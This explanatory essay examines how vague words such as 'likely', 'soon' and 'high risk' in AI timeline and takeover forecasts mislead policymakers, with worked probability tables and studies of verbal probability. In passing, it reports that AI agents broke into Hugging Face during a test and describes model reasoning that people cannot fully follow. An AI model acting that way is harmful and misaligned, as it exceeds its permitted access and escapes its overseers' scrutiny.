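# Vague words in AI timeline forecasts and how policymakers read them

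## The parts of a forecast and what vague words leave out

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, such as being able to do every job that people can do remotely. AI researchers, company executives and professional forecasters make these forecasts, and many of them now address governments directly. Since nobody knows the date, a careful timeline spreads probability over many years. In testimony and headlines, people often reduce the forecast to a phrase, saying that advanced AI is "imminent", that "timelines are short", or that transformative AI (AI defined by the size of its effect on the world) is "likely soon". A listener can accept any of these phrases while assuming a different date, probability or even event from the one the speaker meant.

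### What a usable forecast contains

A forecast that an official can plan around has five parts: the milestone, the time window, the probability, the conditions assumed, and who made the forecast and on what evidence. If the forecaster leaves one out, the reader has to guess it.

It can be hard to tell whether a forecast's milestone has been reached. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The forecasting company FutureSearch still gave only a 43% probability for the milestone it was tracking, citing doubt about whether OpenAI's system was "autonomous" in the required sense. Forecasters try to avoid this problem with a resolution criterion, a test agreed in advance that decides whether the event has happened. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 had no precise criterion, so Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic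 predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to work out what would count as success before arguing that the prediction was unlikely to come true.

A forecast needs both a time window and a probability. The International Business Times headline *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Could Be at Risk by 2030* (2026) includes a year but no probability, so readers can correctly take "could" to mean anything from 2% to 60%.

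A forecast's conditions are easily lost when people repeat it. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, predicts that the automation of AI research and development will pass 99% in late 2032. That date assumes that computing power keeps growing and algorithms keep improving at current rates, so a reader who expects a chip shortage or a moratorium would need a later date.

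Who is forecasting matters because the groups that governments consult have different records. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several of them against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated AI most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. An 18-month test tells us little about anyone's skill at forecasting 2040, but these differences are reason enough to name the group instead of writing "forecasters say".

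### One forecast, five true sentences

Suppose that in December 2026 a forecaster publishes the following forecast of when AI will be able to do all remote work, assuming nobody deliberately slows the research.

| Period | Chance that the milestone arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 10% | 18% |
| 2029 | 12% | 30% |
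| 2030 | 11% | 41% |
| 2031–2035 | 25% | 66% |
| 2036–2050 | 20% | 86% |
| Later or never | 14% | – |

The median date is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having happened. The running total is 41% at the end of 2030. If the 25 points for 2031–2035 fall evenly, at five a year, the total reaches 46% at the end of 2031 and passes 50% in about October 2032.

The most likely year, or mode, is the single year with the highest probability. Here that is 2029, with 12%, so the forecaster gives an 88% chance that the milestone does not arrive in 2029. The median and mode can also differ in real forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the scenario AI 2027 kept to its lead author's most likely year after his median had moved to 2028.

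The 80% interval runs from the date by which arrival has a 10% chance to the date by which it has a 90% chance. The cumulative probability is 8% at the end of 2027 and rises ten points during 2028, so it reaches 10% in about March 2028. It is still only 86% at the end of 2050, so the 90% date is some time after that. If the forecaster gives "never" more than a 10% chance, there is no 90% date.

Five people could describe this forecast to a minister in five different ways. One says the milestone could come "as soon as next year", based on the 8% chance for 2027. Another says "most likely in 2029", based on the 12% chance for that year. A third says "about six years away", which fairly describes the median. A fourth says "probably not before 2031", which is also fair, since there is a 59% chance that the milestone will not have arrived by the end of 2030. The fifth says "perhaps not by 2050",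 based on the 14% chance that it will not have arrived by then.

None of the five has misstated anything. But a minister who hears "most likely in 2029" may well take it to mean "more likely than not by 2029", which the forecaster gives only a 30% chance. An official who hears "about six years away" might treat it as a fixed date and schedule a four-year programme to finish comfortably before it, though the forecaster gives a 41% chance that the milestone comes before the programme ends in December 2030.

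Real forecasts have the same shape, sometimes in a more extreme form. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published separate forecasts in August for an "Automated Coder", which they define as AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it.

| Forecaster | 10% date | Median date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
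| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |

The early dates fall within five months of each other, but the late ones span forty years. All three men could agree that "it could happen in 2027", so that sentence would not show a reader where they disagree.

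Food safety regulators have faced the same problem. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the European Food Safety Authority, acknowledges that verbal descriptions of uncertainty are intuitive, flexible and quicker to produce than numbers. But it warns that ambiguous wording can leave decision-makers to work out the range and probability of the possible conclusions themselves, which is a scientific question that the assessors should answer. Likewise, the minister is less able than the forecaster to work out what "perhaps" meant. The guidance recommends precise definitions, ideally numerical ones, and intelligence agencies and climate scientists have built fixed scales of probability words on that principle.

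### Vagueness, ambiguity and context

Loose wording can fail in three separate ways, each with its own remedy.

A word is vague when it has no sharp boundary. An event next month is soon and an event a century away is not, but no single day of delay seems to turn "soon" into "not soon". Vague words carry information, since a listener who hears "soon" is right to shift some probability towards nearer dates. They also let an uncertain speaker stay truthful. When a decision needs more precision, the forecaster can give a number.

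An ambiguous expression has several distinct meanings, and only a definition, not a number, can show which one is meant. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held an expert workshop in July 2025. The workshop's report, *When AI Builds AI*, uses "AI R&D automation" for any use of AI that speeds up AI research and development, which is already happening. METR is forecasting more than 99% automation, with a median in late 2032. An official who read both documents could conclude that experts disagree wildly about the date, even though the two describe different events.

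The meaning of other words depends on the comparison the speaker has in mind, as "tall" means one height for a jockey and another for a basketball player. METR's research note refers to extremely powerful AI on "medium" timelines, meaning the early to middle 2030s. That is medium compared with the forecasts of the author's colleagues who expect the same thing in 2027, but a defence official whose ships take fifteen years to design and build would call it short. With such words, the speaker has to state the comparison or replace the adjective with a date.

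A forecast can also be exact about the time but vague about the event. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that a senator asked Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, how long it would be before AI systems exchanged messages that people cannot reliably follow. He answered, "Minus 12 months". Hobbhahn was referring to a model whose reasoning was not entirely in English and not fully understandable. It is unclear how much of the reasoning has to be unreadable before the senator's description applies.

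### Who receives these forecasts

Legislators hear about timelines in public hearings, private briefings and policy papers. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reported plans for a closed bipartisan session on 16 September with three well-known AI researchers and advocates. The summary of *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the threat from automated AI research "time-sensitive" enough for Congress to act, which conveys urgency without a date. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills before Congress in early December, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. How soon that regulator must be running depends on the timeline.

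Budget officials need to know which years' budgets could be affected, and defence planners need to know whether a system ordered today will still be useful when it is delivered. For both, the probability that the forecast event happens by a particular year matters more than the year in which it is most likely to happen.

Regulators are the only audience that has begun to specify what it wants from a forecast. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose working-group chairs included Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, is voluntary, as CSET notes. Developers who sign it define tiers of risk for their models. They then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached, and send the document containing these estimates to the EU's AI Office. They may give the estimates as "time ranges or probability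 distributions", and must justify them, including the underlying assumptions and uncertainties. The Code comes close to requiring all five parts of a forecast, but it lets developers submit a range without a probability, so "2027 to 2030" could be an 80% interval or a 30% one.

Journalists read forecasts themselves, and most other people hear about forecasts from them. Mitre (2025) opened his March 2025 testimony to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, by asking what the government would do "if in the next few years" an AI company announced a model equal to a million top programmers. The Washington Times (2025) reported that his employer, the research organisation RAND, was warning lawmakers to prepare for the sudden emergence of "wonder weapons". Mitre had used that phrase and did think such weapons might emerge,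 but he gave no probability for the scenario in his question. A reader of the newspaper's opening line could easily have thought RAND was making a prediction.

Part of the confusion arises because governments and AI researchers use "forecasting" differently. In government, it often means projecting past data forward to inform one decision, as a treasury does with tax receipts. Governments also practise foresight, in which officials write several plausible futures, ask how a plan would fare in each, and look for early signs of which one is coming, without having to say how probable each is. AI researchers use "forecasting" to mean putting probabilities on the dates of unprecedented events, using a mixture of modelling and judgement. An official can therefore mistake an AI forecast for one more foresight scenario or for a projection as reliable as a tax estimate.

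Like Mitre's question, the main argument of CSET's workshop report is about foresight. The report argues that although experts disagree on how likely runaway automation of AI research is, the scenario is possible and its risks are extreme, which "warrants preparatory action now". This is a sound reason to prepare, just as people have good reason to buy fire insurance without a median date for a fire. But it isn't enough when preparations compete for the same money, because policymakers can't rank possible disasters without probabilities.

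### Kokotajlo before the Senate

On 30 September 2026 a Senate homeland security subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The subcommittee was responding to a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. The witnesses included Daniel Kokotajlo, who once made forecasts for OpenAI and now leads a small nonprofit, the AI Futures Project.

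*Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) is the text of a five-minute talk. Kokotajlo told the senators that AI already writes almost all the code at the leading companies, and that the companies are starting to train AI to do the whole research process. He said it is unclear when they will succeed, "but my team and I think it could happen ...", and added, "I personally would guess about 50% chance by end of 2028."

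The first statement alone is compatible with almost any forecast. Someone who gave the event a 3% chance in each of the next thirty years could honestly say "any year now". The second adds a window and a probability, and it changes the speaker from "my team and I" to "I personally". The change of speaker matters because in August Kokotajlo's median for the coding milestone had been more than two years earlier than Lifland's. Liu reports that Hobbhahn told the same hearing that the leading laboratories "could" develop fully automated AI researchers within two years. That window is almost the same as Kokotajlo's, but a senator could not tell whether the two witnesses agreed.

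Kokotajlo's second statement still gave a probability for only one date. The chance for 2027 alone might have been 5% or 35%, and the 50% that fell after 2028 might have been concentrated in 2029 or spread over decades. A senator deciding whether a law can wait for the next Congress would want the figure for 2027. His milestone was also vague. Companies might automate "the whole research process" but keep a few hundred people to choose the projects, and it is unclear whether that would count.

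He also stated no condition in the talk, although his team's August forecasts had assumed that AI development would go as fast as is technically feasible. If the 50% rested on the same assumption, a senator who saw a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to push the milestone past 2028 should have cut it to 40% (0.8 × 0.5). Kokotajlo was himself asking for such a slowdown, proposing that OpenAI and Anthropic reduce the share of their computing power that goes to AI research and development from around half to, for example, 10%. A forecast that assumes nobody intervenes is the right one for arguing for intervention, but the audience has to know that it makes this assumption.

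The figure soon changed. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. This time they forecast the arrival of a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029, the same odds he gave the Senate. Now the whole team expected it in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The largest single reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

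Anyone who had written down "50% by the end of 2028" could see in November that the forecast had changed and ask why, whereas "any year now" fit the old and new forecasts equally well. The new forecast also returned to vaguer wording in places. In their summary, Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 35% to 65% for AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, but wrote that the Superhuman AI Researcher would "likely" arrive in 2027.

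## "Likely", "could" and "high risk": words for probability

Lifland and colleagues wrote "likely", which left readers to supply the probability. Researchers have spent more than sixty years measuring the probabilities readers assign to such words, in work that began at the CIA after a warning about a war.

### The "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia

In March 1951 the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that produced the estimate, what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

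Kent tells the story in *Words of Estimative Probability*, a 1964 essay for the CIA's internal journal. After the misunderstanding with the State Department, he asked his fellow board members what they had meant by the phrase. All of them had agreed to the wording, but one had been thinking of odds of about 20 to 80, another of 80 to 20, and the rest of something in between. This worried Kent more than the misunderstanding itself. The phrase had allowed the board to approve the text without discovering that its members disagreed about how likely an attack was. It was the office's 29th estimate, and he wondered how many of the others had the same problem.

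Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the board, tried to draw up a standard vocabulary. They first listed 11 expressions with odds for each, but decided that intelligence evidence was too rough for such fine distinctions. So they started again from the numbers and settled on five grades.

| Expression | Central probability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 63–87% |
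| Chances about even | 50% | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2–12% |

The ranges leave gaps, so a forecaster who gave AGI a 15% chance of arriving by 2028 would have no word for it. Kent was also slightly inconsistent about "unlikely". He listed it as a synonym for "probably not", which the chart puts at 30%, but told readers it meant about one chance in four.

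Kent wanted analysts to reserve "possible" for important events whose odds they could not estimate, and never to put an adjective in front of it. If analysts used the bare word sparingly, readers would know to make contingency plans when they saw it. "Serious possibility" broke the rule because "serious" implies a probability without specifying it.

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he disparagingly called the "poets", resisted. One told him that he was using artificial definitions to give language "a bogus precision". The poets wanted to keep phrases such as "may well" and "distinctly possible" for cases where the evidence was too thin to justify "probably". Kent thought this let them suggest odds while avoiding responsibility for them. But he conceded their argument that many readers are poets too and will miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. Later evidence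 supports the poets on this point. The US intelligence community now has an official scale, in a directive called ICD 203, but Wintle, Fraser and colleagues found in *Verbal probabilities* that readers without guidance matched its meanings only 32% of the time.

Kent also accepted that the chart had practical problems. Using only its words would restrict the prose intolerably, and he could not see who would tell the head of the CIA that a revision he had just written was against the rules. Even people who wanted fixed meanings had chosen different ones. Analysts who interpreted aerial photographs called something a "possible" missile site when that explanation was more likely than the alternatives, which is close to what Kent meant by "probable". He gave up on printing the chart in every estimate and settled for nagging his colleagues.

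### What analysts and policy officers understood

The same issue of the journal carried a survey, David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*. Wark received replies from 240 intelligence analysts at the CIA, the State Department and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and from 63 policy officers at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. The analysts saw 41 expressions without context and rated each from 0 to 100 chances in 100, in steps of ten, or marked it "not applicable". The policy officers answered a shorter version, which left out "likely" and "may". Wark counted a consensus when at least 70% of answers fell within ten points of the most common one.

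| Expression | Analysts: most common answer | Analysts within 10 points of it | Policy officers: most common answer | Policy officers within 10 points of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90 | 99% | 90 | 94% |
| Probably | 75 | 90% | 70 | 86% |
| Likely | 70 | 83% | not asked | not asked |
| Unlikely | 20 | 80% | 20 | 79% |
| May | 50 | 73% | not asked | not asked |
| Could | 50 | 60% | 50 | 56% |
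| Possibly | 50 | 53% | 50 | 51% |
| Serious possibility | 60 | 49% | 70 | 55% |

Both groups read "almost certainly", "probably" and "unlikely" in much the same way. Where they differed, the policy officers usually gave the lower number, such as 80% for "highly likely" against the analysts' 90%. For "serious possibility", however, the policy officers' most common answer was ten points higher than the analysts', though in 1951 the State Department had read the phrase as much weaker than Kent intended. Answers for this phrase were widely scattered, mostly between 25% and 95%, and the analysts' answers had two peaks. A writer therefore can't assume that policy readers will consistently read it as weaker, or as stronger, than intended.

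Wark's final consensus definition of "likely" still covered a wide range, from 60 to 80 chances in 100, and 17% of the analysts had given an answer outside it. If Lifland and colleagues used the word the same way, they were giving their Superhuman AI Researcher a 60% to 80% chance of arriving in 2027.

Wark suspected that people who disliked putting numbers on words had not returned the questionnaire, which would make the agreement look stronger than it was. However, only one of the 303 people who replied refused to give a number for any of the expressions.

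### Why "could" and "possible" say so little

Wark's table puts "could" and "possibly" near an even chance partly because of his method. When a respondent marked a range of numbers, Wark recorded its midpoint, so someone who thought "possibly" covered everything from 10 to 90 was recorded as 50, the same as someone who thought it meant an even chance. Respondents who had no idea what to answer may also have picked the midpoint of the scale.

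Strictly, "possible" means only "not impossible", so it applies to an event with a 1% chance and to one with a 95% chance. In ordinary speech, people also use it to mean less than probable, and many readers take it that way. *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) pooled 20 studies covering 52 expressions and identified "possible" as an exception to the general agreement on what they meant. Some people put it close to 0% and others close to 50%, so an average somewhere in the thirties matches hardly anyone's reading.

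Kent noticed a further ambiguity in "could". A report that the Soviets "could develop" a certain radar may mean that there is some chance they will, or only that they have the engineers and equipment to do it. When Hobbhahn used the word at the Senate hearing, he might have been forecasting fully automated AI researchers or describing what the companies are capable of. To find out which he meant, a senator would have had to ask him for a probability.

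### Averages agree better than people do

For most other words, Mosteller and Youtz found that the average meaning varied only modestly across their studies, even though these had surveyed students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers with different questions and instructions. They also found that "very" roughly halves the distance to the end of the scale, so if "likely" means 70%, "very likely" means about 85%. They thought such regularities might make it possible to agree on standard meanings.

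But a forecast goes to particular officials, whose interpretations may be far from the average. In *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986) tried to measure what a word meant to one person. They assumed that a word covers a range of probabilities with blurred edges, and they described that range with a membership function, which gives each probability a score from 0 (the word doesn't fit at all) to 1 (the word fits perfectly). For "likely", one person's scores might be 0 at 30%, 0.4 at 55% and 1 at 75%.

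People find it hard to produce such scores directly, so Wallsten and colleagues used comparisons. In two experiments, they showed participants pairs of spinners, like those in a board game, with different shares of the disc coloured in. Participants judged which spinner a given word described better and by how much, and the researchers calculated the scores from these judgements. The resulting curves differed a great deal between people but were stable for each person. Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987), in *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases*, also found that meanings differed substantially between people but held steady over time for each person.

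An adviser who briefs one minister every week can learn what "likely" means to that minister, but the author of a public report can't do this for thousands of readers. People with a professional interest in forecasting also interpret such words differently. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* describes a workshop where the forecasting company Good Judgment tells trainees that in 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave a CIA plan to overthrow Castro a "fair chance" of success. When asked to put a number on "fair chance", one group gave answers from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%.

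### "A small chance" and "unlikely"

Two phrases can describe the same probability but point readers toward opposite conclusions. Suppose a forecaster gives an 18% chance that AI will be able to do all remote work by the end of 2028. Saying there is "a small chance" of this draws attention to the possibility that it will happen, which leads naturally to the argument that the government should prepare. If the same forecast is described as "unlikely", readers focus on the event not happening, and it seems natural to conclude that preparation can wait.

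The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun called this property directionality. In one experiment, participants advised a friend with migraine who was considering a new treatment. Some read that there was "some possibility" it would help, and others that it was "quite uncertain" whether it would. Most of the first group recommended the treatment and most of the second did not, although people judged the two phrases to express about the same probability. This complicates any attempt to fix vague language with a list of numerical equivalents, because a list could assign 30% to both phrases and readers would still act differently on them.

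Kent noted this difficulty in a footnote. If an important event has a 30% chance of happening, he wrote, an analyst who follows the chart and calls it "improbable" will probably sound much more negative than intended. He thought analysts should use a few more words in such cases. Elsewhere he did so himself, explaining that "unlikely" meant odds of about three to one against, or about a one-in-four chance that the event would happen.

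Negative words also tend to be stronger than their positive counterparts. *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1989) tested 18 expressions in three ways and found that, apart from phrases built on the word "chance", positive expressions were closer to 50% than negative ones. Wark's analysts had shown the same pattern, putting "likely" at 70% but "unlikely" at 20%. By their numbers, an AI milestone "likely" to arrive by 2035 has a 70% chance of arriving by then, and one "unlikely" not to arrive by then has an 80% chance.

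### Severity and what the reader already believes

People tend to read the same word as a higher probability when the outcome is worse. Patients think the risk is higher when a doctor says they will "possibly" go deaf than when a doctor says they will "possibly" have trouble sleeping. Psychologists have suggested that patients suspect the doctor of softening bad news and correct for it. An official might treat an AI researcher's "possible catastrophe" in the same way. But an official who suspects researchers of exaggerating to win attention would correct downwards, and we can't tell from the experiments with doctors which suspicion is more common among officials.

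Readers also interpret these words using what they already believe, including how often such things happen. "A good chance of snow" sounds more probable in January than in October. Readers of AI forecasts have no such record to go on, so their prior opinions can strongly affect the number they infer. A "real chance" of AGI by 2030 might sound like 5% to an official who considers the idea fanciful, and like 40% to one who has just come from a briefing at an AI company.

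The average effect of context seems to be fairly small, and Mosteller and Youtz describe it as mild. When Wark put some of his expressions into sentences from real intelligence documents, the most common answers stayed within ten points of those for the same expressions alone. But he had changed the names of people and countries in those sentences to keep readers' opinions from interfering. The subject of an AI forecast can't be disguised in this way, and readers' opinions about AI differ widely.

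### Probability words in AI summaries

When an official asks a language model to summarise a report, the model may turn the forecaster's number into a word, or a word into a number. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked each of 19 models ten times what probability each of 11 expressions stood for. They compared the answers with Mosteller and Youtz's averages for people.

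Averaged across all the models, the answers put the words in the same order as people's do. The models' answers varied most for "possible", as people's do. Their average for that word was about 51, compared with about 37 for people. The models also tended to rate the other words somewhat higher than people did, except for fixed points such as "impossible" and "even chance". So if a model describes a 25% risk as "unlikely", a human reader will tend to infer a lower figure.

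Petridis and colleagues also tested the models' consistency by giving each model a probability, asking for a word to describe it, and later asking what probability that word stood for. The best models' answers were within about five percentage points of the original number on average. Four smaller models missed by more than 25 points on average, which is worse than always answering 50%. An official using a leading model can therefore expect smaller errors than one running a small model on a laptop, but a five-point error is still enough to turn a 10% risk into a 5% one.

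The models have probably improved. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that GPT-4 differed significantly from people on 12 of 17 expressions, and that the medians for "likely" were 15 points apart. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different words and different groups of people. Companies have since released stronger models than either study tested.

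Interpreting probability words in isolation is also easier than interpreting them in a report on a disputed subject. Petridis and colleagues describe earlier work by Belem and colleagues, who found that models assigned the same expression a higher probability when it accompanied a statement they took to be true than one they took to be false. People do this too, but much less. A model that treated AI takeover as far-fetched might therefore understate what a witness meant by "likely" when summarising the testimony. The simplest protection is to tell the model to copy probability words and numbers exactly from the source.

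### Christiano's "high risk"

Paul Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9 November 2026. He helped invent the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), an article in Forbes Australia, reported that Christiano saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", and "meaningful risks even in the next six to 12 months". Both time frames are specific, but the article gives no probability for either risk.

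"High risk" is harder to interpret than "likely", because "risk" can refer to the size of the harm as well as its probability. A 2% chance of a plane crash is a very high risk, but the same chance of rain is not. So a reader of the article could reasonably have put Christiano's probability of a takeover anywhere from a few per cent to well over half.

*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano also told the audience it was hard to say what counted as a high risk, but that if AI development continues as fast as possible, a takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip". He hoped that governments would slow development and so lower the true figure. A week later he gave more numbers in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), so his words can be compared with his probabilities.

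| Christiano's words | Event and window | Number he gave |
|---|---|---|
| "High risk" | AI takeover within three years | "Something like a coin flip", at full speed |
| "Meaningful risk", "pretty severe risk" | AI takeover within 6 to 12 months | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", over one year |
| "Reasonable chance" | AI much better than people at almost everything, within a year | "Maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence, without a slowdown |

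Few readers would have guessed that "pretty severe" meant about 10% and "reasonable" about 33%. Both descriptions make sense given the event, since a 10% chance of losing control of the world is severe. But when an adjective also reflects how bad an event would be, readers can't tell from it how probable the event is.

Retelling also distorted the numbers. "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" is a rough statement about scale, and someone who believed 6% could say it honestly. Constantin (2026) quotes it in full, but the headline, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, turns it into an estimate. Patel's introduction gives a "1 in 3 chance that we could have" superintelligence within a year, which leaves a literal reader wondering whether "could" lowers the odds further. Kent had warned against stacking hedges this way. He pointed out that anyone who took "we believe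 it likely" literally would multiply 75% by 75% and get little better than an even chance.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, kept the 50% and the condition about speed, but left out the three years and changed "takeover" to things ending "disastrously". The subtitle of Wells's article went much further, with the claim that AI "will probably kill most of us". Christiano had said that a takeover was about as likely as not if development went at full speed, and that in a takeover it was "reasonably likely" that many people would die. If "reasonably likely" means 70%, the chance of many deaths within three years is about 35% (0.5 × 0.7), and only on the full-speed assumption. Christiano's remark that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room does not by itself support the subtitle either, because the most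 likely of many causes can have a probability well below 50%.

The coin flip and the 10% rest on different assumptions, so the gap between them need not mean that Christiano changed his mind within a week. A steady 10% a year adds up to only 27% over three years (1 − 0.9³), and reaching 50% would take nearly 21% a year. But the coin flip assumes full speed, and on that assumption he told Patel that the risk over the next year was "significantly more than" 10%. He had also said in Toronto that much of the three-year risk lay beyond the first year. He gave neither audience a three-year figure that allowed for the slowdown he was hoping for, which is the figure a government would need to judge how much danger remained after it had acted.

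A fixed vocabulary would not have helped much with the one-year figure, because a 10% chance of an AI takeover within a year falls under "almost certainly not" on Kent's chart.

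## "Soon", "imminent" and "as early as": words for when

Christiano's 10% probability covered one year. The same 10% spread over fifty years would describe a much smaller danger, so readers need to know the time window to interpret a probability. Forecasters often give the window in words such as "soon" or "imminent", which lawyers, emergency managers and people who write about AI use very differently.

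### How the window changes the number

A steady 10% chance a year gives a 27% chance over three years and a 65% chance over ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The right-hand column of the table is calculated backwards from a 50% chance.

| Window | Chance of the event at a steady 10% a year | Steady yearly chance that adds up to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | 50% |
| 3 years | 27% | 21% |
| 5 years | 41% | 13% |
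| 10 years | 65% | 7% |
| 30 years | 96% | 2% |

A witness who tells a committee that there is "an even chance" of superintelligence, without giving a time frame, could mean any row of that column. Someone writing next year's budget mostly needs to know whether the figure is 50% or 2%.

The same arithmetic helps in judging people who have been saying "soon" for years. If the chance of an event is a steady 10% a year, there is a 35% chance that it won't happen in ten years, so a decade without it is only weak evidence against a forecaster who wrote "10% within a year" every January. Five years without it would be much stronger evidence against one who wrote "50% within a year", because at that rate there is only a 3% chance of going so long without the event. If both had written "soon", readers couldn't tell which forecaster had the worse record.

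### "Soon"

"Soon" means after a short delay, and what counts as short depends on the kind of event. A bus that is coming soon should arrive within minutes, but a geologist might say that a volcano will erupt soon and mean this century. Listeners know roughly how long buses take, but they have no such experience with AGI. One listener may compare the delay with the decades that experts used to predict, another with the time until the next election, and a defence official with the time it takes to build a ship.

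Some warning services give "soon" a fixed meaning. In the UK Met Office's gale warnings for shipping, "imminent" means within six hours of the warning, "soon" means in six to twelve hours, and "later" means in more than twelve. The Common Alerting Protocol, a standard format for emergency messages, has an urgency level for cases where people should act "soon", which it defines as within the next hour. Sailors can learn the Met Office's terms because gale warnings recur every winter, but officials get no such practice with AGI forecasts, which may come from a different forecaster each time.

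"Soon" can also describe when to respond rather than when the event will happen. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that smarter-than-human AI might take another ten years or might follow from a breakthrough tomorrow. It concludes that "humanity should react soon". An official who expects the AI to take the full ten years could still agree, if reacting would take most of that time. But an aide who shortened the conclusion to "superintelligence soon" would be crediting the authors with a forecast they had declined to make.

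### Where in the window readers expect the event

Even an exact window doesn't show whether the danger falls early or late within it. The best evidence on how readers guess the timing comes from New Zealand, where the government rehearsed its response to a volcanic eruption in Auckland in 2007 and 2008. One of the scientists' bulletins gave a 25–50% probability of an eruption within 24 hours, rising to 75–90% within 48 hours. Some participants thought a 50% chance was low, while others thought it was high enough to require immediate action. The bulletins had also used "in the next" and "within the next" interchangeably.

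In *The Communication of Uncertain Scientific Advice During Natural Hazard Events*, Doyle, Johnston and colleagues (2011) tested whether people read "in" and "within" differently in a forecast. They surveyed 179 people, about half of them scientists and most of the rest from emergency management and related work. In one question, participants read that volcanologists saw a 68–88% chance of an explosive eruption either "in" or "within" the next ten years. They then rated the likelihood of an eruption in year 1 and in several later years, from 1 ("extremely unlikely") to 7 ("virtually certain").

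| | "In the next 10 years" | "Within the next 10 years" |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating for year 1 | 4.60 | 4.71 |
| Average rating for year 10 | 5.12 | 4.89 |
| People who rated year 10 higher | 23 | 16 |
| People who rated year 10 lower | 6 | 8 |
| People who rated them the same | 45 | 48 |

The lean towards year 10 was statistically significant with "in" but not with "within", and Doyle and colleagues suggested that using "within" might correct the problem. That was optimistic, because they compared the two years within each group but did not compare the groups with each other. They also treated the lean as a mistake because they assumed that every year was equally dangerous, which the volcanologists' statement did not specify.

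In the ratings, many participants seem to have made a bigger mistake by applying the ten-year probability to a single year. If a 68–88% chance is spread evenly over ten years, the chance for any one year is only 11–19%. The rating terms came from a climate-report scale on which that range counts as "unlikely", but only about one participant in eight chose "unlikely" for year 1, and the most common choice was "likely". An official who made the same mistake with "50% within ten years" would prepare for a 50% chance this year instead of a 7% chance.

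Later studies also found the lean towards the end of the window, but "within" did not reliably remove it. In *Communicating likelihoods and probabilities in forecasts of volcanic eruptions* (2014), Doyle, McClure and colleagues found the lean even in windows of less than a week. "Within" made no difference to it, and scientists did no better than anyone else. In *A tale of two cities* (2015), McClure, Doyle and Velluppillai gave earthquake forecasts to 102 people in Wellington and 98 in Christchurch. Participants judged the risk of a Wellington earthquake to be higher towards the end of a 50-year window. For a large aftershock in Christchurch, their estimates rose at first and then levelled off.

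Aftershocks, however, become less frequent over time. After an earthquake in May 2020, GeoNet (2020), New Zealand's hazard monitoring service, explained that a shock of that size has on average about ten aftershocks of magnitude 4 or more in the first year, seven of them in the first four days. A resident who expected the danger to build up over the year would relax in the first week, when it is greatest. Still, McClure and colleagues found that people's stated likelihood of preparing stayed constant across the window, so misjudging when the risk is highest may harm their plans less than one would fear.

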